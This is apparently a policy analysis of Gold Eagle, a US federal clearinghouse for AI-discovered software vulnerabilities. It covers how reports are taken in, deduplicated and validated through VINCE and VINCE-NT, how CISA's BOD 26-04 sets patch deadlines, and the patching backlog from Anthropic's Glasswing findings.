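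Putting CISA in sole charge before it is restaffed would give a national program to an agency that has lost people and partners, which complicates the critics' case. Treasury's leadership does not solve the staffing problem either, because the order gave the department no extra staff and Gold Eagle still depends on CISA and CERT/CC. According to Moussouris, CERT/CC cannot afford enough analysts for a program of this size. The shortage of people who can check and route reports will limit Gold Eagle more than the choice of department will, though a leader whom researchers already trusted would have had an easier start.

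### Whether the government needs a clearinghouse at all

Other critics would oppose the clearinghouse no matter who ran it. The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, made this argument in June, before the launch. Its main evidence is the record of Automated Indicator Sharing, an older federal program through which CISA and companies automatically exchange signs of attack, such as the address of a malicious server.

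Participation in that program fell 65 percent from its peak in 2020, and by 2024 only 18 federal and 87 non-federal participants were left. The volume of shared indicators rose that year, but a single private platform accounted for 89 percent of the public collection. Many operators ignored the federal alerts because they lacked the context needed to act on them safely.

Throughout this time, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protected companies that shared such information. The group therefore calls the legal obstacles to sharing a myth, and blames government clearinghouses for not delivering anything soon enough to be useful.

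The group would leave disclosure decentralized. AI companies would give their strongest models directly to the people who write and run software, who would scan their own code and write and test patches, following disclosure norms the industry already accepts. They know their systems, so they can tell whether a patch will break something else, and they have a financial interest in staying secure. The group's example is Project Glasswing, where partners found and fixed flaws without sending the details through a government office. The group concedes that Glasswing is run like a club and that its governance needs to change.

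Gold Eagle is voluntary, like the older program, and could lose its contributors in the same way. The older program's history is less useful for predicting whether Gold Eagle's product will be worth having. An operator may receive thousands of attack indicators and have to guess which ones matter, but when it receives a confirmed flaw in software it uses, with a patch attached, the obvious response is to install the patch.

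Glasswing is also mixed evidence. By November, Anthropic knew of patches for only about an eighth of the flaws it had reported to open-source maintainers. A bank has good reason to repair its own code, but much less reason to pay for repairs to a free library that its competitors also use. The decentralized model is weakest for this kind of shared software, which Gold Eagle is supposed to focus on.

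Nobody has to send a flaw to Gold Eagle, and no software maker needs its permission to release a patch. The Internet Governance Project therefore goes too far when it also treats the clearinghouse as part of a "gatekeeping regime", along with the early government access to AI models in section 3 of the order.

A narrower objection is that Gold Eagle duplicates work that others already do. "There's no need for the government to step in here," Stamos told Cybersecurity Dive, because companies were doing the job well. Noah Ringler, who used to lead AI policy at the Department of Homeland Security, could not see why the government needed a separate clearinghouse when it could have put more resources into existing ways of sharing information about flaws. The industry had launched Akrites, Athena and Lightwell within a few months. Before the launch, HackerOne warned against building a system from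 scratch and feared that haste would produce something that "looks like a clearinghouse, but functions like a committee".

Officials have partly answered this objection. They built Gold Eagle's intake on VINCE, which researchers already knew, and CISA says the clearinghouse will supplement private and volunteer efforts without replacing them.

Supporters of a government role reply that the government watches foreign intelligence services and criminal gangs, and so knows things that companies do not. It may know which industry a gang has started to attack or which systems a hostile state wants to sabotage. The clearinghouse could then tell developers which of a hundred serious flaws to fix first. If a power company cannot patch an old control system, the clearinghouse could warn it to protect the system in some other way. Dan Lorenc, the chief executive of Chainguard, called telling people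 about a flaw and what to do about it "a really important role for the government". His company runs Athena, so he has little to gain from promoting a federal alternative. He does not expect people to report to the government first, but thinks they will turn to it when a flaw needs national coordination.

This seems to me the best argument for a federal clearinghouse, but it doesn't support having the Treasury run it, because most of the relevant knowledge is in the intelligence agencies and CISA. The argument also depends on those agencies being willing to share what they know. The White House promised "actionable threat and remediation information" in its release, but section 2(d) of the order requires the clearinghouse to handle flaws and patches only.

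Small organizations are another reason for the government to be involved. A town's water department probably can't scan its own code with Mythos the way JPMorganChase can. Bob Costello, a former chief information officer of CISA, told GovCIO Media & Research that shared information would be most valuable to small operators such as local governments. Even the Internet Governance Project reported wide agreement at a Congressional Internet Caucus panel that organizations struggling with dozens of new flaws a day need some kind of institution to help them.

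Michael Daniel, who coordinated cyber policy in the Obama White House, was less sure that AI calls for new arrangements. He told CyberScoop that perhaps "phishing is still phishing", whether a person or an AI writes the emails, or perhaps AI-driven threats will prove different enough to need their own channels.

Moussouris is between the two camps. She sees value in a clearinghouse that checks reports before they reach maintainers, merges duplicates and sends fixes to everyone affected. But one organization can handle far fewer programs than the full list of critical software, so she would have it choose a small number deliberately and add capacity over time. She thinks a realistic aim for scanning is to stop federal agencies from duplicating each other's work. That aim is much more modest and believable than the White House's promise of coordination "at a speed and scale never seen before".

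### The change of leadership in November

Cairncross, who had presented Gold Eagle to reporters in July, left his post as National Cyber Director four months later. He had held the post since August 2025, according to CBS News' *White House national cyber director leaving his post, official says*. *Trump's cyber chief is leaving before Democrats take over the Senate* (Isenstadt and Curi, 2026) broke the news on November 19 and described the departure as amicable. Its sources said that Cairncross did not want to serve another two years and was leaving in time for the Senate to confirm a successor before Democrats took control in January. But according to *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership* (Matishak, 2026), Trump's aide Stephen Miller had reportedly pushed for his exit and argued that he lacked the credentials for the job.

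Trump first made Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, the acting national cyber director. Within days he decided to nominate her for the permanent post. A nominee cannot also serve as acting director (Starks, 2026, *Kirsten Davies to become national cyber director nominee*), so Trump gave the acting role to Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Davies became a senior adviser in the office and is waiting for the Senate's decision.

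Isenstadt and Curi, Matishak and Starks do not mention Gold Eagle in their reports on the change. The order requires Bessent to consult whoever is National Cyber Director, so a new director does not change the Treasury's formal lead. No known public statement changes the clearinghouse's management, staff or funding. As far as outsiders can tell, the Treasury and CISA were still managing it in early December with their existing resources.

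The change could still affect how the clearinghouse works. Clayton has more standing with Trump than Cairncross seemed to have in the spring. *Trump's top intelligence official is also taking charge of cyber policy* (Isenstadt and Curi, 2026) reports that Clayton became intelligence director in August and that Trump then put him in charge of coordinating AI policy. If he disagrees with Bessent about Gold Eagle, his advice will be harder to ignore. But he also oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA, so companies now have more reason to ask whether the NSA may use the flaws they report.

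The offices that advise Bessent have also lost expertise. Thomas Lind, Cairncross's head of policy, left in June and joined OpenAI in October. Trump's nominee for CISA director, the Palantir executive Michael LoSapio, had a combative confirmation hearing the day news broke of Cairncross's departure. Senators Thom Tillis, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, said they would place holds on the nomination. Starks expected the holds to delay any confirmation until 2027.

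In late November the White House said it was reorganizing how it makes cyber policy and runs cyber operations, according to Federal News Network's *Treasury FinCEN systems latest to be hit by cyber incident* (2026). Trump could move Gold Eagle to another department as part of the reorganization, because no statute requires it to be in the Treasury. The report is mainly about a cyber incident at FinCEN, the Treasury's bureau for fighting financial crime.

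## Receiving, merging and checking vulnerability reports

Before anyone can patch a flaw that reaches Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse has to turn a pile of reports into a confirmed problem that someone is responsible for fixing. This takes five steps:

1. Arrange who scans which software (deconfliction).
2. Take in the reports.
3. Merge reports of the same flaw (deduplication).
4. Check that the flaw is real (validation).
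5. Open a disclosure case, a private online workspace where the finder, the software's maker and a coordinator deal with the flaw together.

Officials described this process in July and again in August, and the two descriptions differ on where a report goes first.

### Where a report enters

According to The Record, Cairncross told reporters that a platform built with the Software Engineering Institute's help would be Gold Eagle's "intake portion", and that VINCE would be its hub for coordination and for sending out information. Others understood VINCE itself to be the intake point. Cybersecurity Dive called it the core of the program and wrote that anyone could use it to report a flaw to Gold Eagle. Steptoe likewise told its clients that reports enter VINCE, which refers them to Gold Eagle for triage, a first sorting by urgency.

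On August 14 CISA described reports flowing in the opposite direction, from Gold Eagle to VINCE. According to Jamison's summary, Gold Eagle takes in reports of flaws found with AI, checks them and removes duplicates. Cases are then opened in VINCE for the reports that meet the requirements for coordinated disclosure. CISA presented Gold Eagle as an additional reporting channel. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* quotes CISA guidance telling people to "continue to use VINCE" for "traditional vulnerability disclosure".

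The August description is better supported. It is later and more specific, and it comes from the agency that sponsors VINCE. It also fits Cairncross's July description of the intake platform and the VINCE hub as separate parts. VINCE's public form is further evidence, because each submission covers a single product. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects in the spring, so it would have needed hundreds of forms to report flaws across them.

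Ruggiero, of the Software Engineering Institute, however, told Cybersecurity Dive in August that VINCE itself "will ingest AI-scale vulnerability reporting". Most likely, the sorting software is an addition to VINCE that CISA calls Gold Eagle and the institute considers part of its platform. GovCIO Media & Research also wrote that the clearinghouse works within VINCE, and quoted CISA's promise of "new tooling that supports the core VINCE platform". Either way, software sorts the AI-generated reports before an analyst reads them.

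Neither Jamison nor *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* gives an address or a file format for the new channel, so a company with thousands of findings to report would probably have to ask CISA or the Treasury how to submit them.

### Arranging who scans what

Cybersecurity Dive reported at the launch that the government wants to spread finders and their AI models across as much software as possible. To do this, Gold Eagle's staff would have to know who was scanning which version of each program and with which model.

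Officials have not explained how participants would share their scanning plans, or said whether any have done so. A company might hesitate to share its plans because they could reveal which software it depends on or where it suspects a weakness.

Some overlap is also useful. Mythos Preview found a vulnerability in FFmpeg code that automated tools had already tested heavily. If Gold Eagle's staff crossed a program off the list after one scan, they could miss vulnerabilities that a stronger model would find. They would do better to record which model scanned the program and how thoroughly, and to send a second team when a much better model became available.

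### Merging and checking reports

Analysts checked reports for duplicates long before Gold Eagle. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program* describes an initial analysis in which staff assess whether the flaw exists and compare the report with earlier ones. Idaho National Laboratory, a government research center, supports CISA in this work. Bean (2026), who leads the laboratory's disclosure team, adds in *Vulnerability Disclosure handling* that analysts search the CVE catalog and old cases to make sure a flaw is new.

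Duplicates can be hard to recognize because finders describe the same mistake in different ways. One might report that a program crashes, another that an attacker can read its memory, and a third might point to a line of code. A practical test is whether one patch would resolve all three reports. Software can suggest matches by comparing the product, version and affected code. A missed match wastes some of an analyst's time, but merging reports of two different flaws is more dangerous because the maker may patch one and close the case with the other still open to attack.

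Gold Eagle could change the most for maintainers by validating reports. In the process Bean describes, analysts ask the software's maker to confirm a finder's claim. A separate laboratory assesses the technical impact if necessary, and steps in when a maker or finder does not cooperate. This works well when the maker is a company with a security team, but it is much harder on a volunteer who maintains a software library, because checking the report is a large part of the work. If Gold Eagle validated reports before sending them on, the volunteer would receive only confirmed flaws.

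CISA has not explained how Gold Eagle validates a report. It could run the finder's proof of concept, a short program or file that triggers the flaw, against an isolated copy of the software. It could also have an AI model read the report and judge whether it is plausible. Running the proof of concept gives much stronger evidence, but it requires a working copy of the software, which is easy to get for an open-source library and much harder for a power plant's control system.

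CISA evaluates each submission to the VINCE form against its requirements for coordinated disclosure, according to a supporting document quoted in Chemical Facility Security News' *OMB Approves CISA CVD Program ICR* (2026). A report of a real flaw may therefore not lead to a case. In its August description of Gold Eagle, CISA applies the same kind of test to the reports Gold Eagle receives but doesn't specify the requirements. The closest published guide is CERT/CC's list of the cases it accepts and declines in VINCE.

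### How a VINCE case works

VINCE has been in use since 2020. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Reporting Form* has fields for the product and version, a technical description of up to 20,000 characters, the conditions an attacker would need, and the tools the finder used. The finder can attach one file of up to 10 megabytes, and CERT/CC encourages finders to include a proof of concept. The form also has a separate box for comments that CERT/CC will not publish or show to the software's maker.

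Finders can stay anonymous in two ways. Someone who submits the form without an account and under a false name reveals very little, but cannot follow the case or answer questions in it. CERT/CC's *For Reporters* suggests instead creating an account with a disposable email address and a pseudonym. The finder can then take part in the case, and the other participants see only the pseudonym. CERT/CC shares a finder's contact details with the maker and credits the finder in anything it publishes, unless the finder asks it not to on the form.

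A new report is "pending" until CERT/CC's analysts decide whether to take it. CERT/CC typically replies within 24 to 48 hours, although an older CERT/CC page allows three days, and a decision can take longer than a reply. Its analysts are more likely to accept a report if:

- the maker has been silent for about two weeks;
- the flaw affects several makers at once;
- it could cause damage across a country or the world;
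- the finder wants to remain anonymous.

They generally decline reports that score low for severity or that only request a CVE number, and they may decline reports without strong evidence. Reports about software with few users often score too low, because the severity score depends partly on how widely the software is used.

Once the analysts accept a report, they open a case and invite the makers of the affected products. Everyone in the case can read the original report and the whole discussion, including messages posted before they joined. A finder has to message the analysts privately to tell them something in confidence, but participants cannot message each other privately. Each maker marks its product as affected, unaffected or unknown, as CERT/CC's *Case Handling* explains. The analysts usually share a draft of the public advisory with the participants before publishing it.

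CERT/CC generally aims to publish 45 days after it first tries to contact the maker, though it will negotiate. It may publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw. It has the final say over what appears on its own website, but finders can publish their findings at any time.

CERT/CC brings people together and sets a timetable, but the maker still has to write the patch. Choosing which flaws to fix first is a separate problem, and so is the risk of storing reports of so many unpatched flaws in one place.

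CISA also assures finders that flaws reported through its coordinated disclosure program are not subject to the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which federal agencies decide whether to tell a maker about a flaw or keep it secret for intelligence work. CISA's statement does not mention Gold Eagle, and it's unclear whether the assurance covers a report that enters the clearinghouse but never qualifies for a case.

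### CISA's move to VINCE-NT

CISA launched VINCE-NT ("Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment – New Technology"), the successor to VINCE, on September 17, as planned. The main change is that CISA hosts and manages VINCE-NT itself, whereas CERT/CC hosted VINCE with CISA's sponsorship (French, 2026, *New CISA-hosted VINCE-NT system revealed for coordinated vulnerability disclosure*). CISA's disclosure team owns the platform and can connect it to the agency's internal tools, according to Poireault (2026, *CISA Upgrades Vulnerability Reporting Platform with More Automation*).

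CISA says the new platform has a clearer form, better tools for sorting reports and sharing files, and more automation in publishing advisories. It also gives CISA's team more detailed statistics on its cases. French's outlet asked CISA for details of the automation and the security improvements but had received no reply by publication.

CISA planned to move active cases to the new platform over the following weeks and leave closed ones in the old system. The rule CERT/CC posted above its own form says that from November 17, anyone who wants CISA to act on a report has to use VINCE-NT. Finders can still contact CERT/CC through the old VINCE. The cutoff has passed, but I have found no account of how strictly CISA enforces it.

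Neither French nor Poireault mentions Gold Eagle, so its place in the new arrangement has to be inferred. In August, CISA said qualifying reports would open cases in VINCE. Since CISA now handles its own cases in VINCE-NT, any Gold Eagle case it coordinates would probably open there. No public statement confirms that Gold Eagle's sorting software is connected to VINCE-NT.

The move also makes CERT/CC's role less certain. In August, a month before CISA took over its own casework, Ruggiero described the sorted reports as going to CERT/CC's analysts. CISA may still pass some of Gold Eagle's reports to CERT/CC, or it may now keep most of them. If both receive reports, they will need to compare them regularly. Otherwise one finder could report a flaw to CISA and another report it to CERT/CC, and the maintainers would hear about it twice, which Gold Eagle is supposed to prevent.

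### An invented example: three reports, one case

Suppose hospitals across the country use an open-source library to open medical scans. The library, the finders and all the numbers in this example are invented.

An AI company's model finds that a damaged scan can crash the library. The company sends this to Gold Eagle with several hundred other findings. Two days later a hospital group checks its own systems with a different model and reports that an attacker could read patient data from the program's memory. An independent researcher then submits a third report through VINCE-NT under a pseudonym and attaches a file that triggers the crash.

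The sorting software detects that all three reports involve the same version of the library and the same function. An analyst runs the researcher's file on an isolated copy, sees the crash, and confirms that the memory leak comes from the same mistake. One patch would fix both problems, so the analyst merges the reports. The analyst finds no earlier case and no CVE number for the flaw.

CISA then opens one case and invites the library's two maintainers, the three finders, and two companies that build the library into their scan viewers. The maintainers receive one report of a confirmed flaw, with a test file, instead of the three separate claims they might have had to investigate. The merged case is also more useful than any single report. The AI company had described only a crash, which the maintainers might have given low priority without knowing about the patient data.

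If the researcher had emailed the maintainers directly, Gold Eagle would have merged only the other two reports. The maintainers would have had to notice for themselves that the researcher's report described the same flaw.

Merging duplicate reports could save analysts time. Suppose Gold Eagle receives 1,000 reports, and 400 of them repeat a flaw that another report in the batch already describes. If an analyst needs two hours to check each claim, the 600 distinct claims would take 1,200 hours, or 30 weeks for one person working 40 hours a week. Checking all 1,000 reports separately would take 2,000 hours, or 50 weeks.

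The number of confirmed flaws depends on how many of the claims are false:

| | 10 percent of claims false | 50 percent of claims false |
|---|---|---|
| Reports received | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Distinct claims after merging | 600 | 600 |
| False claims | 60 | 300 |
| Confirmed flaws | 540 | 300 |
| Hours of checking | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Hours per confirmed flaw | 2.2 | 4 |

The lower error rate is close to the one reviewers found in the spring when they checked Mythos Preview's most serious findings. The higher rate is a guess at how often reports might be wrong if anyone could submit them. The calculation is slightly too favorable to Gold Eagle because it assumes that merging reports takes no work, although an analyst would have to confirm many of the matches.

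### What could limit the benefit

Moussouris correctly objects that deconfliction works only among participants, and CISA has not claimed otherwise. In *Gold Eagle*, a post on the website of her company, Luta Security, she expects a modest gain, with participants perhaps wasting less computing power on the same targets. This weakness matters less for merging, because Gold Eagle can merge two reports it receives even if their finders had never heard of it when they started scanning.

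Lorenc expects most finders to report flaws to the software's maker first. CERT/CC usually recommends this too, and suggests that finders ask for its help if the maker does not respond. That advice makes sense for one researcher with one flaw, since the maker knows the code best and involving another organization could slow things down.

Having every finder contact the maintainers first works less well when thousands of AI-found flaws affect the same few volunteers. The maintainers still have to read all the duplicates and false reports, and Gold Eagle mostly receives the cases that have already gone wrong. A few AI companies and large scanning projects can produce an enormous number of reports. If they agreed to send their findings in open-source code through Gold Eagle, it could relieve maintainers of much of the sorting, even if everyone else kept reporting directly. Neither CISA nor the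 White House has announced such an agreement, and Anthropic has reported thousands of flaws directly to maintainers.

Lorenc told Cybersecurity Dive that the worry about validation was "probably a bit outdated", because organizations using Mythos and similar models have become much better at separating real flaws from false ones. He is probably right about experienced teams with the best models. When a model can write a working exploit, much of the checking is already done, and an analyst may only need to rerun the exploit.

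Gold Eagle cannot count on every finder being that careful. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which supports many open-source projects, warned in *The AI-driven shift in vulnerability discovery* (2026) that people with no expertise can now easily find real flaws and just as easily produce convincing reports of flaws that don't exist. Moussouris wrote in July that checking was still largely human work, even at Anthropic. Better models should therefore shorten checks on reports from trusted participants, but reports from unknown finders will still need a full check. Gold Eagle could save time by treating the two groups differently, though it would have to keep checking a sample of reports from the trusted group in case the group's standards slipped.

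The shortage of analysts is the most serious of these problems. Cybersecurity Dive warned that without more money, reports could wait weeks or months for review. CERT/CC tells finders that it may decline even a high-quality report because its time and resources are limited.

Maintainers on GitHub received about 5,200 private reports in 24 days in March. If 40 percent were duplicates and each remaining claim took two hours to check, as in the invented batch, checking them would take about 6,240 hours, or about 45 analysts working full-time over the same period. Gold Eagle will not receive every GitHub report, but vulnerabilities are also reported outside GitHub.

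The Software Engineering Institute's answer is the automated sorting and ranking that Ruggiero described. This should help a great deal with obvious duplicates and reports that lack evidence, but less with plausible reports on complicated software, where someone may have to build a test system and then persuade the maker to respond. Ranking moves the most urgent reports to the front of the queue without shortening it, so less urgent reports may wait even longer.

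CISA's main practical step so far has been VINCE-NT, which gives its team better tools and direct control of its cases. But DiMolfetta (2026) reported on October 23, in *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years*, that Lindsey Cerkovnik, the chief who led that work, was leaving to start a new job in November. Her departure came about a month after VINCE-NT launched, while CISA was moving its casework onto the platform.

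Moussouris advises any new clearinghouse to record a baseline early, so that people can later tell whether the clearinghouse helped. For this half of Gold Eagle's work, the useful figures would be the number of reports received, the shares that were duplicates or false, and how long a report typically waited for an analyst. VINCE-NT already produces case statistics for CISA's team, so CISA could publish these totals without revealing any unpatched flaw.

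## Deciding what to fix first and getting patches out

After an analyst confirms a flaw, someone has to decide how urgent it is, the software's maker has to write a patch, and everyone who runs the software has to install it. Gold Eagle can advise on each step. Its staff can ask again if a software maker ignores a report or a power company leaves a patch uninstalled for a year, but they cannot order any company to act.

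*AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* reports that Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, called for "ruthless prioritization" at a security conference in August. But the government has not explained how Gold Eagle ranks flaws. The best available guide is the ranking method that CISA, which helps run the clearinghouse, gave federal agencies in June.

### Binding Operational Directive 26-04

CISA issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, "Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk", on June 10, 2026, eight days after Trump signed the order. It builds on a 2019 directive about systems connected to the internet and a later one about flaws that attackers were known to be using. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) tells agencies to answer four questions about each flaw:

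- **Exposure:** Can outsiders reach the affected system over a public network such as the internet?
- **Known exploitation:** Is the flaw in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog, a public list of flaws that attackers have already used?
- **Automation:** Can an attacker reliably automate the whole attack, from finding targets to breaking in?
- **Impact:** Would a successful attacker gain total control of the system, or only partial control?

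CISA publishes answers to the last three questions for every flaw that has a CVE number. Each agency has to work out the exposure of its own systems. The four answers together set the deadline, as CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* lays out:

| | Hard to automate, partial control | Hard to automate, total control | Easy to automate, partial control | Easy to automate, total control |
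|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not known to be exploited, not exposed | Next upgrade | Next upgrade | 60 days | 60 days |
| Not known to be exploited, exposed | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days |
| Known to be exploited, not exposed | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days and a check |
| Known to be exploited, exposed | 14 days | 3 days and a check | 3 days | 3 days and a check |

"Next upgrade" means the patch can wait until the system's next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild. The "check" is a search for signs that an attacker has already broken in, which is needed because patching does not remove an attacker who is already inside.

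Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, said that only 1 percent of the flaws in agencies' systems needed a patch within three days and that more than 60 percent could wait for the next upgrade, according to AFCEA's *CISA Issues Binding Directive on Security Updates to Federal Agencies*.

The directive binds civilian agencies in the executive branch. It does not cover national security systems or certain systems run by the Department of War and the intelligence agencies. It also does not bind states or private companies, though it will affect some companies through their government work. CISA told agencies to check that their contracts let them comply. FedRAMP, the program that approves cloud services for federal use, applies the directive's deadlines to cloud providers when attackers are known to be exploiting a flaw. It also requires providers to assume that an attack can be automated unless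 they have evidence that it cannot.

Agencies had until August 9 (60 days) to update their procedures and until December 7 (180 days) to adopt the deadlines. They also have to identify every system that outsiders can reach. Many had blocked the internet addresses CISA uses to scan their systems from outside, according to IANS Research's *Prep for CISA's New Patch Requirements and Timelines* (2026), and CISA told them to unblock these at once.

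The law firm Wiley called the deadlines "bordering on unrealistic" in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026). It also pointed out that CISA gave no instructions for flaws that have no patch, or for flaws that attackers are using but CISA has not yet added to its catalog. In response to doubts about the pace, Butera said that agencies could manage three days and that this was why CISA had not chosen 24 hours.

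Their record gives some reason for doubt. In Infosecurity Magazine's *US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said that the catalog already held over 1,600 flaws and that agencies were missing the deadlines for fixing them. But CISA is setting short deadlines in practice. On Tuesday, October 27, DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws*, reported on flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, that could let an attacker take over a government web server without a password.

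### The same flaw at a hospital, a bank and a federal agency

Moussouris argues that a central clearinghouse cannot rank patches in a single order that is always right for a hospital, a bank and a federal agency. CISA's criteria offer a way to test this argument.

Suppose all three use the same fictional file-sharing program, and someone discovers a flaw that lets anyone who can connect to it take total control of the server. The attack is easy to automate, but nobody has used it yet. The bank's server is open to the internet because customers use it to send in mortgage documents. The agency and the hospital use the program only on their internal networks.

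| | Open to the internet? | Deadline before any known attack | Deadline after CISA adds the flaw to its catalog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | Yes | 3 days | 3 days and a check |
| Federal agency | No | 60 days | 3 days and a check |
| Hospital | No | 60 days | 3 days and a check |

Moussouris is right about flaws that nobody has attacked yet. If Gold Eagle told everyone to patch within three days, the agency and the hospital would drop other work for a flaw that could wait. If it gave everyone 60 days, the bank would stay open to attack for two months. The bank has the most urgent problem, but only the agency has to follow the directive.

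Once attackers start using the flaw, the same deadline applies to all three. If this attack were hard to automate, the deadlines would differ even after attackers started using it, with three days for the bank and 14 for the other two. But a single national warning makes sense for the most dangerous flaws.

CISA's four questions do not cover the harm that a patch might cause, so someone at the hospital has to weigh it. If the hospital's copy of the program runs on the computer that controls a scanner, and the scanner's manufacturer has to approve any change, patching within three days could mean canceling patients' scans or running untested software on a medical device.

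As CISA defines the four criteria, only exposure depends on the organization, although the published answers on automation and impact can be incomplete or hard to verify, as Wiley warned. Moussouris goes a little too far when she writes on Luta Security's website that two or possibly three of the criteria are subjective and specific to each organization. Gold Eagle could therefore send everyone the same facts about a flaw and leave each organization to add what it knows about its own systems. For a newly found flaw, Gold Eagle's staff would often have to supply those facts themselves, because CISA publishes its answers by CVE number and a new flaw may not have one.

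### Why fixing is the bottleneck

The best public figures on how many flaws get fixed come from Anthropic, which reports flaws to open-source projects as part of Project Glasswing. In July, Moussouris wrote that maintainers had patched only 97 of the nearly 1,600 valid flaws Anthropic had reported, or about 6 percent. In November, the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed. Another 4,866 had been reported to maintainers but not marked as fixed, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). By that count, about 4 percent had been fixed.

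These two counts are not comparable, so the apparent fall from 6 to 4 percent is misleading. Anthropic publishes a dashboard with totals and a separate ledger that lists individual findings. Moussouris took her 97 from the dashboard, which counts a flaw as patched if "a patch has landed after the report was sent" (*About this dashboard*). VulnCheck took its 217 from the ledger. Cornelißen (2026) compared the two records in *Glasswing* and found that on November 2 the dashboard listed 629 patched flaws, of which the ledger marked only 217 as "fixed".

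Moussouris's July figures also date from May 22. And "valid" is too strong a word for all of them, because Anthropic had sent 1,129 of the 1,596 reports straight to maintainers who asked for them, with a warning that some might be false. The dashboard's totals for May and November give a fairer comparison:

| | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws patched, as far as Anthropic knew | 97 | 629 |
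| Share patched | 6.1 percent | 12.4 percent |
| Flaws with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of patched flaws doubled, but the number without a patch tripled. Over those 164 days, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. At that rate, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the November backlog, even if Anthropic sent no more reports. The real backlog is smaller, because some reports are false or duplicates and maintainers may decide that others are not worth fixing.

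VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) also compares the 217 fixes with all 37,966 findings and calls the result "a staggering failure". That comparison is unfair to maintainers because Anthropic had not yet reported almost 33,000 of the findings to them. Most of those were still waiting to be checked. In October, Anthropic reported in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that its reviewers had checked about 6,000 of more than 29,000 findings by hand. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, as Cornelißen notes, which may explain some of its sharp tone.

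VulnCheck is right that much of the work has moved to maintainers. Anthropic's new scanning service lets projects request a scan and sort through the results themselves, and the company has sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who wanted all of them. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, said in November that he had received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had looked at, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were low severity and nine were still undecided. Since October 26, cURL has required people to report less serious flaws in public, because the private reports had become an "avalanche".

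Inflated severity ratings add to the problem. Cornelißen cites an analysis in which Anthropic's Claude models rated 91.5 percent of flaws as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 percent. If almost every report is rated urgent, the rating does not help a maintainer choose where to start. Gold Eagle could help a lot just by having an experienced analyst correct the ratings.

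Commercial software makers are moving faster, although outsiders can see less of their work. By May, one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks had over five times as many patches as usual, according to Anthropic. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October, Krebs on Security reported in *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). That was more than in any earlier full year, and Microsoft credited language models for the volume. Companies with large engineering teams can evidently write patches roughly as fast as AI finds flaws, which a two-person open-source project cannot do.

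### The race between patches and attackers

More patches mean more work for the people who install them. Microsoft combines many fixes in each update, so a hospital does not have to install 1,400 patches one by one. But its staff still have to test the updates, restart machines and deal with anything that breaks.

VulnCheck estimates that attackers use about 1.4 percent of the flaws that become public, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). If that rate held for Microsoft's October fixes, attackers would use about 20 of the 1,400. So far, they have used an even smaller share of the flaws found by Anthropic, two of the 442 that VulnCheck has traced to the company. That is partly good news, since the goal is to patch flaws before attackers notice them.

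These low rates are the best argument for ranking flaws. An organization that patched the right 20 immediately could patch the rest more slowly. But nobody knows in advance which 20 those will be, and attackers' habits could change. Writing an exploit used to take skill and time, which limited how many flaws were worth attacking. Cybersecurity Dive reported that hackers can now use AI to create one within minutes of a flaw's discovery, so the old rate may understate the risk.

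Attackers often have a head start too. In March the security firm Mandiant said that exploits appeared an average of seven days before patches. An installation deadline can't help until a patch exists, but a warning to switch off the affected feature might.

Once a patch is released, the remaining delay depends on how quickly users install it. Exploited flaws typically take three months to patch, according to figures from Moody's, the credit rating firm, that Infosecurity Magazine reported in October. Suppose an exploit appears on day 0 and the patch on day 7. An agency that installs the patch within three days is open to attack for at most 10 days, while an organization that takes three months is open to attack for about 97.

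### What a clearinghouse could add

Gold Eagle could help unpaid maintainers most by providing engineers. Cybersecurity Dive suggested that experts taking part in the clearinghouse could help developers understand and fix flaws. An engineer could, for instance, send a maintainer a draft patch and a test showing that it works. The maintainer would still have to review the patch, because a hasty one can break other people's software, but reviewing a good patch usually takes less time than writing one.

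This help will soon be more urgent. Anthropic plans to cut its disclosure period for high and critical flaws to 30 days in January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). A shorter period makes sense if attackers are likely to find the same flaws with their own models. But maintainers with a backlog may not finish a patch in 30 days, and the details could become public before they do.

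Gold Eagle has no new funding to pay for engineers. Krell objects that coordination "does not create the engineers, maintenance windows or vendor resources" needed to install fixes. Moussouris proposes that governments pay maintainers directly, and that companies profiting from closed-source software be required to spend part of those profits on the open-source libraries they use. HackerOne suggested in CyberScoop that the clearinghouse work with NIST on guidelines that help maintainers review patches faster, including with AI. Guidelines would cost much less than engineers, but they will do little for volunteers who have no spare time.

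Makers eventually stop issuing patches for old versions of their software, although hospitals and factories may go on using them for years. Users sometimes write their own patches, and Gold Eagle could tell other users about them. It would have to test them first, because a patch from a stranger could easily contain a mistake or a deliberate back door, and a government recommendation would spread it widely.

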